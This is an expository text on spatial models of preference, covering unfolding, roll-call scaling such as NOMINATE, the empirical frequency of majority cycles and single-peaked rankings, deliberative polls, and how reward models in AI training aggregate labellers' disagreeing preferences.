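| Ideal point | Ranking | Midpoint at the right-hand end |
|---|---|---|
| below 1 | abcd | a and b |
| 1 to 2.5 | bacd | a and c |
| 2.5 to 3.5 | bcad | b and c |
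| 3.5 to 5 | cbad | a and d |
| 5 to 6 | cbda | b and d |
| 6 to 7.5 | cdba | c and d |
| above 7.5 | dcba | none |

For example, a person at 4 is 1 away from c, 2 from b, 4 from a and 6 from d, so her ranking is cbad.

van Schuur, in *Techniques for secondary analysis*, gives a real case that runs the other way. Psychologists ranked four statements about what shapes people: their environment (a), their understanding of their situation (b), their emotions (c) and their inborn characteristics (d). Six rankings occurred: abcd, bacd, bcad, cbad, cdba and dcba. We can recover the line in three steps.

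1. Only a and d ever come last, so they are the ends. The ranking abcd then puts b next to a, and the axis is a, b, c, d, which runs from nurture to nature.
2. Going through the rankings from abcd to dcba, the preference between b and c reverses before the preference between a and d. The midpoint of b and c is therefore to the left of the midpoint of a and d.
3. In symbols, (b + c)/2 < (a + d)/2, so b − a < d − c. Environment and understanding are closer together than emotions and inborn characteristics.

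If the two midpoints were reversed, bcda would replace cbad in the middle of the list. Both rankings are single-peaked on the axis, but no one set of positions on a line can produce both, so a line allows only seven of the eight single-peaked rankings.

With four options, the comparison in step 3 is all we can learn about distances. Positions of 0, 1, 2 and 10 generate the same seven rankings as 0, 4, 5 and 10. Tversky (1992), in *Clyde Hamilton Coombs*, describes the result as a scale between a simple ordering of the options and one that also orders all the distances between them. More options allow more comparisons. For a given axis, van Blokland-Vogelesang (1993), in *Unimodal Social Preference Curves in Unidimensional Unfolding*, counts two possible orders of the midpoints with four options, 12 with five and more than 4.4 billion with nine.

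### When the rankings do not fit

van Blokland-Vogelesang deals with imperfect rankings by looking for the order of midpoints that requires the fewest swaps of neighbouring options in people's rankings. van Schuur keeps everyone in the data and drops options instead. Unfolding allows people to want different things, but they must agree on what the options are like, and an option that people perceive differently has no single place on the line.

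His method uses only the options that each person picks as favourites. If a, b and c lie on a line in that order, nobody should pick a and c but not b. If half of 100 people pick each option, and picks of different options are independent, we expect 100 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 12.5 such errors by chance. Two errors would therefore suggest a common line, but 12 would not. The method starts with the three options that fit best and adds others as long as the errors stay well below the number expected by chance.

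In 1960 Joseph Bennett and William Hays extended unfolding to several dimensions. Later computer programs for this task had a flaw that occupied researchers for decades. Since only the order of a person's preferences matters, a program may replace her ranks with any numbers in the same order, and these numbers can be almost equal. Putting all the people in the middle of a circle and all the options on its edge then gives a nearly perfect fit, whatever the rankings were. Busing shows this with a standard data set in which 21 business students and their wives ranked 15 breakfast items. One well-known program put most of the items on a circle around many of the people. The statistician Willem Heiser conjectured that published maps looked meaningful only because the programs had stopped too early.

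### NOMINATE

In the 1950s, Coombs asked people to choose between shades of grey and found that such choices are partly random. Statistical models of voting include this randomness. The best known is NOMINATE, short for "nominal three-step estimation", which the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed in the 1980s for roll-call votes in the US Congress. It condenses the hundreds of votes in a two-year Congress into scores for each member on the main ideological dimensions (McCarty, Poole and Rosenthal, *X-Politics*, 2009).

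Each roll call offers two outcomes, one for yea and one for nay, and each outcome has a position. A legislator whose ideal point is at distance d from an outcome gets the utility

β · exp(−d²/2) + error

from voting for it. The utility follows a bell curve, highest when the outcome is at her ideal point. The number β measures how much policy matters relative to the random error. In two dimensions, d² is the squared difference on the first dimension plus w² times the squared difference on the second, where w is the weight of the second dimension. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the probability of a yea vote is Φ(u), where u is the difference between the two utilities without their errors and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

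The Voteview project publishes the current version, DW-NOMINATE. Its estimates for the House and Senate together are β = 7.83 and w = 0.41. Suppose that the yea outcome is at 0.5 and the nay outcome at −0.5 on the first dimension, and that they do not differ on the second. A legislator at 0 then votes yea with probability 50%, one at 0.1 with probability 75% and one at 0.2 with probability 91%. If the legislators at 0.1 and 0.2 vote yea and one at −0.2 votes nay, the model gives these votes a probability of 0.75 × 0.91 × 0.91, or about 63%. If the legislator at −0.2 also votes yea, the probability falls to 6%.

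The likelihood is this product over all legislators and roll calls, and estimation looks for the positions that maximize it. The program first adjusts the roll calls, then the legislators, then β and w, and repeats these steps until the likelihood stops rising. For each roll call, Voteview reports the midpoint between the two outcomes and a spread, which reflects how far apart they are.

Votes alone do not determine the scale, so by convention scores run from about −1 to 1, liberals have negative scores, and the first dimension has a weight of 1. Members who serve in several Congresses link the scores over time. Voteview notes that adding a new Congress slightly changes the scores of recent members.

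### A Bayesian model

In 2004 Joshua Clinton, Simon Jackman and Douglas Rivers proposed a simpler utility function, the negative squared distance plus a normal error. For a legislator at x, with outcomes at y for yea and z for nay, the difference between the two utilities before the errors is

(x − z)² − (x − y)² = 2(y − z)x − (y² − z²).

The probability of a yea vote is Φ(bx − a), where b = 2(y − z)/σ, a = (y² − z²)/σ, and σ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two errors. A legislator at a/b, the midpoint between y and z, is equally likely to vote either way, and b measures how sharply the vote separates left from right. Educational testers use the same formula for exams, with pupils in place of legislators and questions in place of roll calls.

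The votes determine a and b but not the two outcomes themselves. Outcomes at 0.5 and −0.5 with σ = 1 give the same probabilities as outcomes at 1 and −1 with σ = 2. Shifting, stretching or flipping the whole line also leaves every probability unchanged. Researchers therefore either set the mean position to 0 and the variance to 1 and choose which end is left, or fix two legislators, for example at −1 and 1. In d dimensions, fixing d + 1 legislators is enough if their positions do not all lie in a space of fewer dimensions.

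Clinton and his co-authors use Bayesian methods. They start with a prior distribution for every unknown quantity and draw many complete sets of positions, with sets that fit the votes better appearing more often. The draws show how uncertain each position is. For example, a legislator who rarely votes has a wide range of plausible positions. The share of draws in which one legislator is to the left of another estimates the probability that this is the true order.

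The two utility functions differ most for legislators far from both outcomes, who still see a large difference between them under squared distance but are almost indifferent under NOMINATE. In 2013 Royce Carroll and co-authors, including Poole and Rosenthal, fitted a mixture of the two functions to many sets of roll-call data, and the estimates were very close to NOMINATE's bell curve.

### Choosing the number of dimensions

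A common measure of fit is the share of votes that a model classifies correctly, meaning that it gives the legislator's actual choice a probability above one half. Voteview's two-dimensional joint scaling of the House and Senate classifies 87.21% of nearly 17 million choices correctly. On its own, this figure overstates the model's success because most roll calls are lopsided, and guessing that everyone votes with the majority would be right about 66% of the time. Voteview also reports the proportional reduction in error relative to that guess, which is 0.62, meaning that the model makes 62% fewer errors.

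Adding a dimension cannot worsen the best fit to the same data, since the extra dimension can go unused. Any improvement in fit may therefore reflect only noise. Researchers check how much each extra dimension improves the classification, or they hide some of the votes, estimate positions from the rest and test how well the model predicts the hidden votes.

Anna Bogomolnaia and Jean-François Laslier proved in 2007 that min(n, m − 1) dimensions are enough to fit any n rankings of m alternatives exactly. Elkind and colleagues give short arguments for both n and m − 1.

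We can fit n voters in n dimensions by giving each voter her own axis. On voter i's axis, each alternative is at minus its rank in her ballot, so her favourite is at −1, her second choice at −2, and so on. Voter i is at a large number M on her own axis and at 0 on all the others. Her squared distance from an alternative is then M², plus 2M times its rank in her ballot, plus the sum of its squared ranks in everyone's ballots. If M is large enough, the alternatives she ranks higher are closer to her.

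Any set of rankings of m alternatives can be fitted perfectly in m − 1 dimensions by placing the alternatives at the corners of a regular simplex, which is an equilateral triangle for three alternatives and a regular tetrahedron for four. Each ranking then has its own region, where the nearest corner is its first choice, the next nearest is its second, and so on. The triangle has a region for each of the six rankings of three alternatives, including those of the Condorcet cycle, so a perfect two-dimensional fit to three alternatives is no evidence of structure.

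The bound is nearly as low as possible. If k voters rank k alternatives in the same circular order, each starting one place later than the previous voter, as in the Condorcet cycle, their rankings do not fit in k − 2 dimensions. When there are more alternatives than voters, n − 1 dimensions are sometimes too few. For example, the two rankings abcd and dbca do not fit on a line, so they need a plane. For strict rankings, Elkind and colleagues describe finding the exact number of dimensions for every n and m as an open problem.

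### How much a small space leaves out

In 1977 I. J. Good and Nicolaus Tideman counted the rankings that can occur when the alternatives have fixed positions and each voter prefers closer ones. On a plane, at most 18 of the 24 rankings of four alternatives can occur. With ten alternatives, the limit is 916 of about 3.6 million.

Thorburn, Polukarov and Ventre (2022), in *Error in the Euclidean Preference Model*, study how often a profile fails to fit the Euclidean model and how large the error is. They derive a lower bound on the probability that a random profile contains one of the circular patterns just described. With 100 voters and 20 alternatives, the bound implies that fewer than one random profile in a million fits the model in two dimensions.

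The error can be measured by taking the best possible map of an existing profile, drawing a new ranking at random and finding the closest ranking that the map can represent. In some cases, the two rankings must disagree on at least 7% of all pairs of alternatives on average. This bound applies only if the profile contains at least as many different rankings as the space can represent, and it assumes that every ranking is equally likely. Real voters' rankings are more alike than random ones, so the result does not show how badly a map of a real electorate fits.

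### Congress and other legislatures

Poole and Rosenthal found that for most of American history a one-dimensional model correctly classified about 83% of votes in Congress, and a two-dimensional model about 85%. Voteview's *DW-NOMINATE Scores With Bootstrapped Standard Errors* reports that two dimensions correctly classify 87.78% of votes in the House and 86.1% in the Senate. The first dimension has mostly run from liberal to conservative, and according to Voteview's *About the project*, the second reflects differences within the major parties. In the mid-twentieth century, the second dimension separated northern from southern Democrats, who disagreed over civil rights.

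As this split faded, voting became nearly one-dimensional. In the 109th Congress (2005–2007), the first dimension alone accounted for about 93% of choices on non-unanimous roll calls. Voteview also described later Congresses, up to the early 2010s, as nearly one-dimensional, with at least 90% of votes classified correctly. The political scientist Bonica notes that these models predict votes so well that scholars have come to see Congress as fundamentally one-dimensional.

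However, legislators vote only on what reaches the floor. Suppose 100 legislators hold left or right views on the economy and on religion, with 25 in each of the four combinations. If the leaders allow votes only on the economy, one dimension classifies every vote correctly, although the legislators disagree just as much about religion. In 1992 James Snyder showed that committees that keep bills off the floor can make a legislature appear to have fewer dimensions than it does.

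Party discipline has a similar effect. If every member always votes with her party, one dimension again fits perfectly, but it measures only party membership. Members of the same party get the same score, however much they disagree in private.

Scaling votes in the British House of Commons can put MPs in the wrong order. Arthur Spirling and Iain McLean pointed out in 2007 that left-wing Labour MPs who rebelled against a Labour government voted with the Conservatives, so the scaling placed them between the two parties. In the European Parliament, Simon Hix, Abdul Noury and Gérard Roland found that the main dimension was left–right, with a weaker second dimension that partly reflected support for European integration.

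### Why a line of voters does not imply single peaks

A one-dimensional model can fit votes perfectly even when the voters' rankings are not single-peaked. In the earlier tax example with a running cost, five people's rankings of the 0%, 10% and 40% rates were single-crossing but not single-peaked on any axis. For each pair of rates, a cut-off income separates the people who prefer one rate from those who prefer the other, so a one-dimensional model classifies all 15 choices correctly.

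The voting models allow this because they estimate the outcomes of each roll call separately, so the 10% rate can have one position against 0% and another against 40%. Single-peakedness requires each rate to keep the same place on the axis in every comparison. A near-perfect one-dimensional fit is therefore evidence for an order of the voters, as in single-crossing preferences, but much weaker evidence for an order of the alternatives.

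Classification errors make estimated positions a less reliable guide to legislators' full rankings. If a model gets 87% of choices right and its errors are independent, it gets all three comparisons among three options right for only about two thirds of legislators. To test single-peakedness, researchers need each person's comparisons of the same options, which roll calls rarely provide.

The opposite mismatch occurs when people with single-peaked preferences cast votes that do not fit a cut-off. A left-wing legislator may reject a compromise because it does too little, while a right-wing one rejects it because it does too much. If "nay" means keeping the status quo, their voting together is hard to explain with a cut-off. In 2022 JBrandon Duck-Mayr and Jacob Montgomery found that an unfolding model that allows for such votes fitted votes in the 116th House of Representatives (2019–2021)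 better than the standard models.

### Circles and city blocks

Xingchen Yu and Abel Rodriguez used a circle instead, so that the two extremes can be neighbours. They compared circular and ordinary models of House votes from 1988 to 2019, and the circular model consistently explained the votes better from the 112th Congress (2011–2013) on. Like preferences that are single-peaked on a circle, a good circular fit does not rule out majority cycles.

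On a map with several dimensions, we must also choose how to measure distance. With ordinary distance, we can rotate the map without changing any distance, so we cannot tell from the votes which directions correspond to real issues. If we instead add up the differences on each issue, as when walking along city blocks, most rotations change the distances, so the axes become meaningful. In 2025 Sooahn Shin, Johan Lim and Jong Hee Park built a Bayesian voting model on this idea and applied it to the US House in the 1890s, when members divided by region as well as by party.

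The choice of axes matters outside politics too. Tversky reports that Coombs and his wife Lolagene, a demographer, studied how many children people in many countries wanted. An ideal number of children and an ideal balance between boys and girls described people's preferences better than separate ideal numbers of boys and girls.

Bruno Escoffier and co-authors showed in 2024 that with city-block distance on a plane, at most four alternatives can be some voter's last choice. There is no such limit with ordinary straight-line distance, because alternatives placed around a circle can each be the farthest from some voter.

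Changing the measure of distance does not stop a model with enough dimensions from fitting any set of rankings. Zeitlin and Coupette (2026), in *Real Preferences under Arbitrary Norms*, prove that n rankings of m alternatives fit in min(n, m − 1) dimensions under a family of distance measures, including both of these. They conjecture that the same holds for every distance defined by a norm, the general mathematical notion of length. They also cite a growing body of work finding that a few ordinary dimensions fit political preferences poorly.

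### Do ordinary voters have positions on a line?

Members of Congress are professionals who vote on the same questions under pressure from parties. In 1964 Philip Converse argued that most citizens' views have much less structure. In American surveys from the 1950s, he classed only about 2.5% of the public as ideologues, people who judged politics on an abstract scale such as liberal to conservative. He also measured how well a person's position on one domestic issue predicted her position on another. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the average was 0.53 for congressional candidates and 0.23 for the public. Many people also gave different answers when asked the same question two years later.

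In 2018 Benjamin Lauderdale, Chris Hanretty and Nick Vivyan estimated that a single ideological dimension accounted for about one seventh of the variation in Americans' opinions on prominent issues. Stable views that did not follow this dimension and answers that changed from one survey to the next each accounted for about three sevenths.

The issues that make up "left" and "right" also differ between countries. Ariel Malka, Yphtach Lelkes and Christopher Soto compared economic and cultural attitudes in 99 countries. People with conservative cultural views leaned left on economics more often than right. A researcher who used one left–right line for both kinds of issue would therefore misplace many people.

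David Broockman argues that a middle score in a one-dimensional model often reflects a mixture of views, some of them extreme, so the score measures how consistently a person sides with one camp. If views on health care and immigration run from 1 (far left) to 7 (far right), a voter with 4 on both issues and a voter with 1 on one and 7 on the other have the same average, but only the first wants moderate policies.

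Anthony Fowler and co-authors (2023) tried to distinguish centrists from voters with mixed views. If policies are ordered by how conservative a person must be to support them, a centrist supports the mildly conservative ones and rejects the strongly conservative ones, while someone with mixed views may do the reverse on some issues. Their statistical model estimates the probability that each respondent's answers follow this left-right line, that they follow no common dimension, or that the respondent was not paying attention. It classified most Americans as following the line, including many with moderate scores.

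The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the surveys that Fowler and his co-authors used mostly asked people to support or oppose a single policy. A "no" to one proposal does not show whether the respondent wants something slightly different or far more extreme. To test whether her preferences are single-peaked, a survey would have to ask her to rank several policies on the same issue.

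## Where shared orderings arise, and how often majorities cycle

Whether people's rankings of several options fit a line depends largely on what they are ranking. A single quantity, such as a budget, a tax rate or the temperature of a shared office, is the clearest case and the one Black had in mind, because everyone agrees on the order of the options from lowest to highest.

Preferences over parties and candidates are often close to single-peaked on a left–right scale, although the order on that scale is a matter of opinion. In August 2022, the main candidates in a special election for Alaska's seat in the US House were the Democrat Mary Peltola and two Republicans, Sarah Palin and the more moderate Nick Begich. Only about 6% of the ballots that ranked at least two of the three put Begich last, and he would have beaten either rival in a pairwise vote. The ranked-choice count eliminated him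 first because he had the fewest first choices, and Peltola won.

### When the middle option comes last

Options that differ in two ways can still form a line if people trade one attribute against the other. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of coal, which is cheap but dirty, natural gas, which is cleaner but more expensive, and wind, which is cleaner and more expensive still. For the line to hold, the middle option has to be a good enough compromise. Suppose coal scores 10 for cost and 0 for cleanliness, wind scores 0 and 10, and gas scores 6 on both. However a voter weighs the two attributes, either coal or wind averages 5 or less, so gas never comes last. If gas scored only 4 on both, a voter who weighed them equally would rank it last. A third attribute, such as the number of local jobs,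 can also disrupt the order.

A private alternative to a public service can keep preferences from being single-peaked even when the vote is on a single quantity. Suppose a town can spend 4, 8 or 12 thousand per pupil, taxing each household 2, 4 or 6 thousand respectively. One family values the public schools at 6, 14 and 20 thousand at these spending levels. It could also pay 9 thousand for a private school, which it values at 24 thousand.

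| Spending per pupil | Public school, after tax | Private school, after tax and fee | Family's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 13 | private |
| 8 | 10 | 11 | private |
| 12 | 14 | 9 | public |

The family would prefer more spending to less if there were no private school. Because there is one, the family ranks the levels 12, 4, 8. It likes the middle level least because it would pay more tax than at 4 for a school that its child does not attend. If a childless voter ranks the levels 4, 8, 12 and a poorer family that cannot afford the fee ranks them 8, 12, 4, the three rankings form a Condorcet cycle.

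People may also prefer either extreme to a compromise because they think half measures fail. During the Vietnam War, some Americans wanted their country either to win decisively or to leave, and liked a limited war least. Majorities can cycle if some voters rank escalation first, withdrawal second and a limited war last, while doves rank withdrawal first, a limited war second and escalation last, and moderates rank a limited war first, escalation second and withdrawal last. If every voter ranked a limited war either first or last, preferences would satisfy a never-middle condition, which would prevent a cycle.

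### Adding an issue to split a majority

The political scientist William Riker thought that politicians create cycles on purpose. In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), he argued that a party that keeps losing on the main issue can gain by raising another issue that divides its opponents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he read Arrow's theorem as a mathematical proof that populist democracy is impossible.

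Suppose 60 of 100 voters want low tariffs, so a party that wants high tariffs keeps losing. The party then also proposes to ban slavery in new territories. The possible policies are low tariffs without a ban (a), low tariffs with a ban (b) and high tariffs with a ban (c).

| Voters | Tariffs | Ban | What matters more to them | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | low | against | tariffs | abc |
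| 25 | low | for | the ban | bca |
| 20 | high | for | tariffs | cba |
| 20 | high | against | tariffs | cab |

The new proposal, c, beats the old policy, a, by 65 votes to 35. But b beats c by 60 to 40, and a beats b by 55 to 45, so the majorities now form a cycle.

Slavery was Riker's main historical case. One of his examples is the Wilmot Proviso of 1846, an attempt to amend a bill funding peace negotiations so that it banned slavery in any land taken from Mexico. He assigned each faction in Congress a ranking of the possible outcomes and concluded that the majorities formed a cycle.

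In *Democracy Defended*, the political scientist Gerry Mackie disputed the cycles Riker found in his historical cases. His main objection was that Riker had attributed rankings to groups on weak evidence, and that more plausible rankings produced no cycle. Roll calls rarely show full rankings, so whether a cycle appears can depend on the ranking assumed for one faction. Mackie's challenge does not refute Riker's account of strategy, because a party can gain by splitting its opponents whether or not a cycle results.

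### How often random rankings would cycle

With three alternatives and no ties, the three pairwise majority votes can turn out in eight ways, two of which are cycles. If all eight were equally likely, the probability of a cycle would be 25%, which is a baseline for judging whether cycles are rare.

They are not independent, because each voter's own ranking is transitive. In Weddepohl's notation, each voter has +1 or −1 on each of the comparisons a against b, b against c and c against a. If all six rankings are equally likely, any two of these numbers have a correlation of −1/3. In a large electorate the three margins are approximately normally distributed, and the probability that all have the same sign is

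1/4 − (3/2π) · arcsin(1/3) ≈ 8.8%.

*Estimating the Probability of a Voting Cycle* (Song 2021) puts the probability of a cycle at 8.77%. Another common model treats every possible division of the voters among the six rankings of three alternatives as equally likely, which lowers the probability to 6.25%. With more alternatives, random rankings produce cycles more often.

Random rankings are a poor model of a large electorate because they make every pairwise vote an expected tie, so chance alone decides the winner. If 52% of a population prefers a to b, most of a million randomly chosen voters will almost certainly prefer a too, so whether majorities cycle in such a large sample depends mainly on whether they cycle in the population. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore take distributions of preferences from surveys instead of theory, and examine how well the majority in a sample represents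 the majority in the population.

### Cycles in elections and surveys

Most elections record only first choices, so researchers have used voter surveys and ranked ballots from smaller bodies. In *Who's Afraid of the Big Bad Cycle?* (1992), Feld and Grofman analysed 36 elections held by professional associations, unions and non-profit organisations in England and Ireland. Every one had a Condorcet winner. If voters had ranked the candidates at random, this would have happened about 4% of the time, even with just three candidates in each election.

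Van Deemen (2014), in *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet's paradox*, reviewed the evidence and called the question "still unsettled". By Song's count, the review covers 47 studies published from 1955 to 2010, but only 265 elections in total. Researchers who find a cycle also have more reason to publish than those who do not, so a tally of published cases can overstate how common cycles are.

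Song later used a larger data set of surveys from 1977 to 2019, in which Germans rated politicians on a scale from −5 to 5. Among 181,579 groups of three politicians rated in the same survey, 206 (0.11%) produced a cycle, counting some with ties. The rate for random rankings is 8.77%.

Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, studied surveys taken after 253 national elections in 59 countries. More than 420,000 respondents had rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale, and Barbaro and Kurella converted the ratings into rankings, with ties. None of the 212 parliamentary elections produced a cycle that left the country without a Condorcet winner. Of the 41 presidential elections, only Peru's in 2011 did.

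Barbaro and Kurella then drew 10,000 new samples from each survey to test how much the results depended on who answered. In 198 of the parliamentary elections, no sample contained such a cycle. In the Peruvian presidential election, about a quarter of the samples did, but the cycle disappeared when they weighted respondents to correct for under-represented groups of voters. Majorities also formed cycles below a Condorcet winner in four elections. The data are survey ratings rather than votes, and Barbaro and Kurella placed any party that a respondent had not rated at the bottom of that respondent's ranking. Replacing missing ratings with the party's median rating made little difference to how often cycles occurred.

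Cycles do occur in real electorates. Kurrild-Klitgaard's *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting* (2001) describes one in a poll that asked Danish voters to compare possible prime ministers in pairs. Song reports that Kurrild-Klitgaard later found another in a 2015 poll on four possible Republican candidates for US president. In earlier work on national elections, Barbaro and Kurella find only two likely cases, in Denmark in 1994 and the United States in 2016.

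Ranked-choice voting now also provides ballots from large public elections. *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (2026) uses ballots from Australia, Scotland and the United States. Ranked-choice ballots show at least one majority cycle, among the three leading candidates for a Minneapolis city council seat in 2021.

### How often rankings fit an axis

Researchers had long assumed single-peaked preferences without checking how common they were. In *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries* (2014), Vincent Conitzer wrote that he knew of no empirical study of the question. PrefLib, an online database that Nicholas Mattei and Toby Walsh set up in 2013, has made such studies easier. It held 701 elections when *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (Boehmer and Schaar, 2022) added 7,582 from other sources.

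Their collection consists mostly of sports results, music charts and rankings of cities, countries and universities, where a "voter" may be a race, a day or a criterion. To compare the data sets, they drew 500 elections with 15 candidates and 30 voters from each of 12 sets. The table lists their results alongside two earlier sources that they and Song describe.

| Rankings | No Condorcet winner, or a cycle | Single-peaked |
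|---|---|---|
| Boehmer and Schaar's 6,000 elections | 14% have no outright winner; 6% have not even a weak one | 1.3% |
| Netflix users' film ratings, three or four films at a time | cycles in about 0.05% of groups of three | 0.03% |
| American Psychological Association presidential elections, five candidates | no outright winner in under 0.3% of cases in most of the data | no evidence of restricted domains |

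Of the 79 single-peaked elections in the first row, 77 come from weekly rankings of martial arts fighters, which hardly change from one week to the next. The voters in these elections agreed on most of the ranking as well as on an axis.

Few of the other elections were close to single-peaked. Removing ten of the 15 candidates made only 56% of elections single-peaked, and about half needed at least 23 of the 30 voters removed. Boehmer and Schaar also report a study of two sets of ballots from the 2002 Irish general election, each with nine candidates and over 10,000 voters. In both, more than 95% of the voters would have to be removed for the rest to fit one axis. A given axis allows only 0.07% of the possible rankings of nine candidates, so even a 5% share would be far more than expected by chance. The same ballots came much closer to a two-dimensional version of single-peakedness.

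### Why majorities rarely cycle without an axis

In the Netflix data, both cycles and single-peaked profiles are rare. A cycle depends on majorities, whereas a single voter can stop a profile from fitting an axis. When more than 350 people have rated the same three films, each film is almost certain to be somebody's last choice, so no axis fits every voter. Even if each voter had a 99% chance of fitting a given axis, the probability that 1,000 independent voters all fitted it would be about 0.004%.

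Majorities can be transitive even if the options have no shared order at all, as long as some are generally more popular than others. Suppose that 100 voters hold these rankings:

| Ranking | abc | acb | bac | bca | cab | cba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | 40 | 20 | 20 | 8 | 8 | 4 |

Every ranking of a, b and c occurs, so the profile is neither single-peaked nor value-restricted. But a beats b by 68 votes to 32, b beats c by the same margin, and a beats c by 80 to 20. Voters who depart from the common ranking do so in different ways, and after opposite rankings cancel, no remaining voter ranks c first.

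Song's data suggest that this is how the German ratings work. He compared 41,512 pairs of politicians with different median ratings. The politician with the lower median won the pairwise vote in only 213 pairs (0.5%), and never when the medians differed by more than one point. If the more popular candidate almost always wins, the majority relation follows the order of popularity, which cannot contain a cycle.

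Cycles are therefore more likely when there are few voters, when the options are about equally popular, or when each voter judges a different quality. Boehmer and Schaar's city rankings meet the first and last conditions, because their voters are 12 measures of the quality of life. Only 37% of these elections have an outright Condorcet winner, compared with about 96% in most of the data sets where the votes are similar to each other.

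These findings mainly concern candidates, parties and products, most of which had to attract some support before anyone rated them. They are weaker evidence about votes on policy packages, where a proposer can choose any point in a space of several issues, as in McKelvey's theorem. Legislatures rarely record a full set of pairwise votes on such packages, so nobody knows how often majorities cycle over them.

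### Can discussion create a shared ordering?

List and colleagues used data from nine Deliberative Polls to test whether deliberation brings people's preferences closer to single-peakedness. In these polls, organisers interview a random sample of the public and invite them to spend a weekend discussing an issue. Participants receive balanced briefing materials, talk in small groups with trained moderators, question competing experts, and answer the interview questions again at the end.

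The polls covered 13 issues with three to five options each. Nine of the issues came from six polls for Texas electricity companies, and concerned ways to meet demand for power and broader goals such as low cost and a clean environment. The other four concerned tax-sharing between towns around New Haven, the New Haven airport, the British monarchy and Australia's head of state. For each issue, both before and after the weekend, List and colleagues found the axis that fitted the most participants and recorded the share it fitted.

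| Public attention before the poll | Issues | Share that fits, before | Share that fits, after | Change | Change among the less informed | Change among the better informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (electricity policies, tax-sharing) | 7 | 48.6% | 62.7% | +14.1 | +13.3 | +20.9 |
| Moderate (electricity goals) | 3 | 30.8% | 42.4% | +11.6 | +10.3 | +13.0 |
| High (monarchy, head of state, airport) | 3 | 75.1% | 74.5% | −0.6 | −10.6 | +8.1 |

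The last three columns give changes in percentage points. The average increase over the 13 issues was 10 points, and nine of the increases would be statistically significant by the usual test. The largest was on tax-sharing in New Haven, where the share rose from 51.5% to 80.3%. The four options on that issue had an obvious order, from full local control through voluntary agreements and state incentives to compulsory sharing.

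The last two columns split the participants by how many factual questions they answered correctly at the end, and cover only the ten issues with enough such questions. The fit always improved more among the better informed. This counts against the idea that participants simply copied the rankings of politicians they trusted, though people who learn more may also differ in other ways.

The increases did not come from people agreeing on what to do, since the probability that two randomly chosen participants shared a first choice fell on nine of the 13 issues. List and colleagues attribute the pattern to "meta-agreement", meaning agreement on which dimension is at stake rather than on which option is best. Riker had accepted that discussion might produce a common view of the political dimension, but expected this only on "issues of minor importance". List and colleagues reply that an issue can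 be important without attracting much public attention.

They suggest that heavily publicised issues improved little because people had already discussed them. The data give this only weak support. All three heavily publicised issues had three options, and with three options at least two thirds of any set of strict rankings must fit some single axis. These issues started at about 27% of the range above the minimum, hardly higher than the 23% for issues with little publicity.

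Most of the polls also lacked a control group, so the weekend might not have caused the change. An experiment in New Haven helps rule out other causes. Half of the participants discussed the airport first and the other half discussed tax-sharing first, and in both groups most or all of the increase on tax-sharing came around the session on that subject. List and colleagues call their standard errors a rough guide to the precision of their estimates, because they chose the best axis after seeing the rankings and it often changed over the weekend.

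All 13 issues in the polls had a Condorcet winner both before and after the weekend of deliberation, so there was no cycle at the top for deliberation to remove. This was true even of two issues on which the best axis had at first fitted only about 24% of participants. Deliberation changed the winner on eight issues. In Australia, participants switched from favouring a directly elected president to favouring one appointed by parliament, while people from the original sample who had not attended still preferred direct election when interviewed again.

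## Finding or imposing a simple structure on AI users' preferences

An AI assistant answers many people who disagree about what a good answer is, so the company that trains it has to settle their disagreement, as a committee does. In the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, labellers compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The company uses these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each response a single numerical score, and then trains the assistant to produce responses with high scores. The labellers act as the n voters, and the possible responses to a prompt are the m alternatives.

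### One shared ranking or one shared axis

Most reward models assume that a labeller prefers response a to response b with probability 1/(1 + e^(r(b) − r(a))), where r is the model's score for a response. Under this formula, the Bradley–Terry model, one ranking is correct and any departure from it is a random error. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) argues that labellers may instead disagree because their values differ.

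A shared axis is a weaker assumption, because it lets users disagree about the best point. They might agree that three answers run from short (a) through medium (b) to long (c) and still want different lengths. Suppose 51 of 100 users rank the answers abc, 40 rank them bca and 9 rank them cba. All three rankings are single-peaked on this axis, and the median user's favourite, the short answer, beats each of the others by 51 votes to 49.

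A Bradley–Terry reward model nevertheless gives the medium answer the highest score. Halpern and colleagues explain that if training compares all the responses equally often and any response may receive any score, the scores rank the responses by their average share of the votes, as the Borda count does.

| Response | Share against a | Share against b | Share against c | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
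| a (short) | – | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| b (medium) | 49% | – | 91% | 70% |
| c (long) | 49% | 9% | – | 29% |

Many developers first replace the labellers' votes on each pair with the majority's choice. The reward model then ranks responses by how many of these pairwise votes each one wins, so the short answer comes first. With or without this step, the reward model does not record that the users want three different lengths.

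### Cycles among many responses

A reward model gives each response a numerical score, so its rankings cannot form a cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that if no pair of responses ties, some reward model agrees with the majority on every pair exactly when there is no Condorcet cycle. Such a reward model therefore exists if an odd number of labellers have single-peaked preferences on the same axis.

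They also prove that cycles are almost certain when labellers rank many responses at random. If there are at least three labellers and all rankings are equally likely, the probability of a cycle is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂m), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants and m is the number of responses. This bound approaches 1 as the number of responses grows, though other researchers have mistakenly described the result as being about a growing pool of labellers. With three responses, the probability stays below 9% however many labellers there are.

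A cycle becomes more likely as the number of responses grows. With three labellers, each separate group of three responses forms a cycle with probability 1/18, independently of the others. Thirty responses contain ten separate groups, so the probability of at least one cycle is at least 1 − (17/18)^10, or 44%. With 300 responses it is over 99%. But the expected share of all triples that form a cycle is still 1/18. Under the theorem, a cycle exists somewhere, though most triples may have none.

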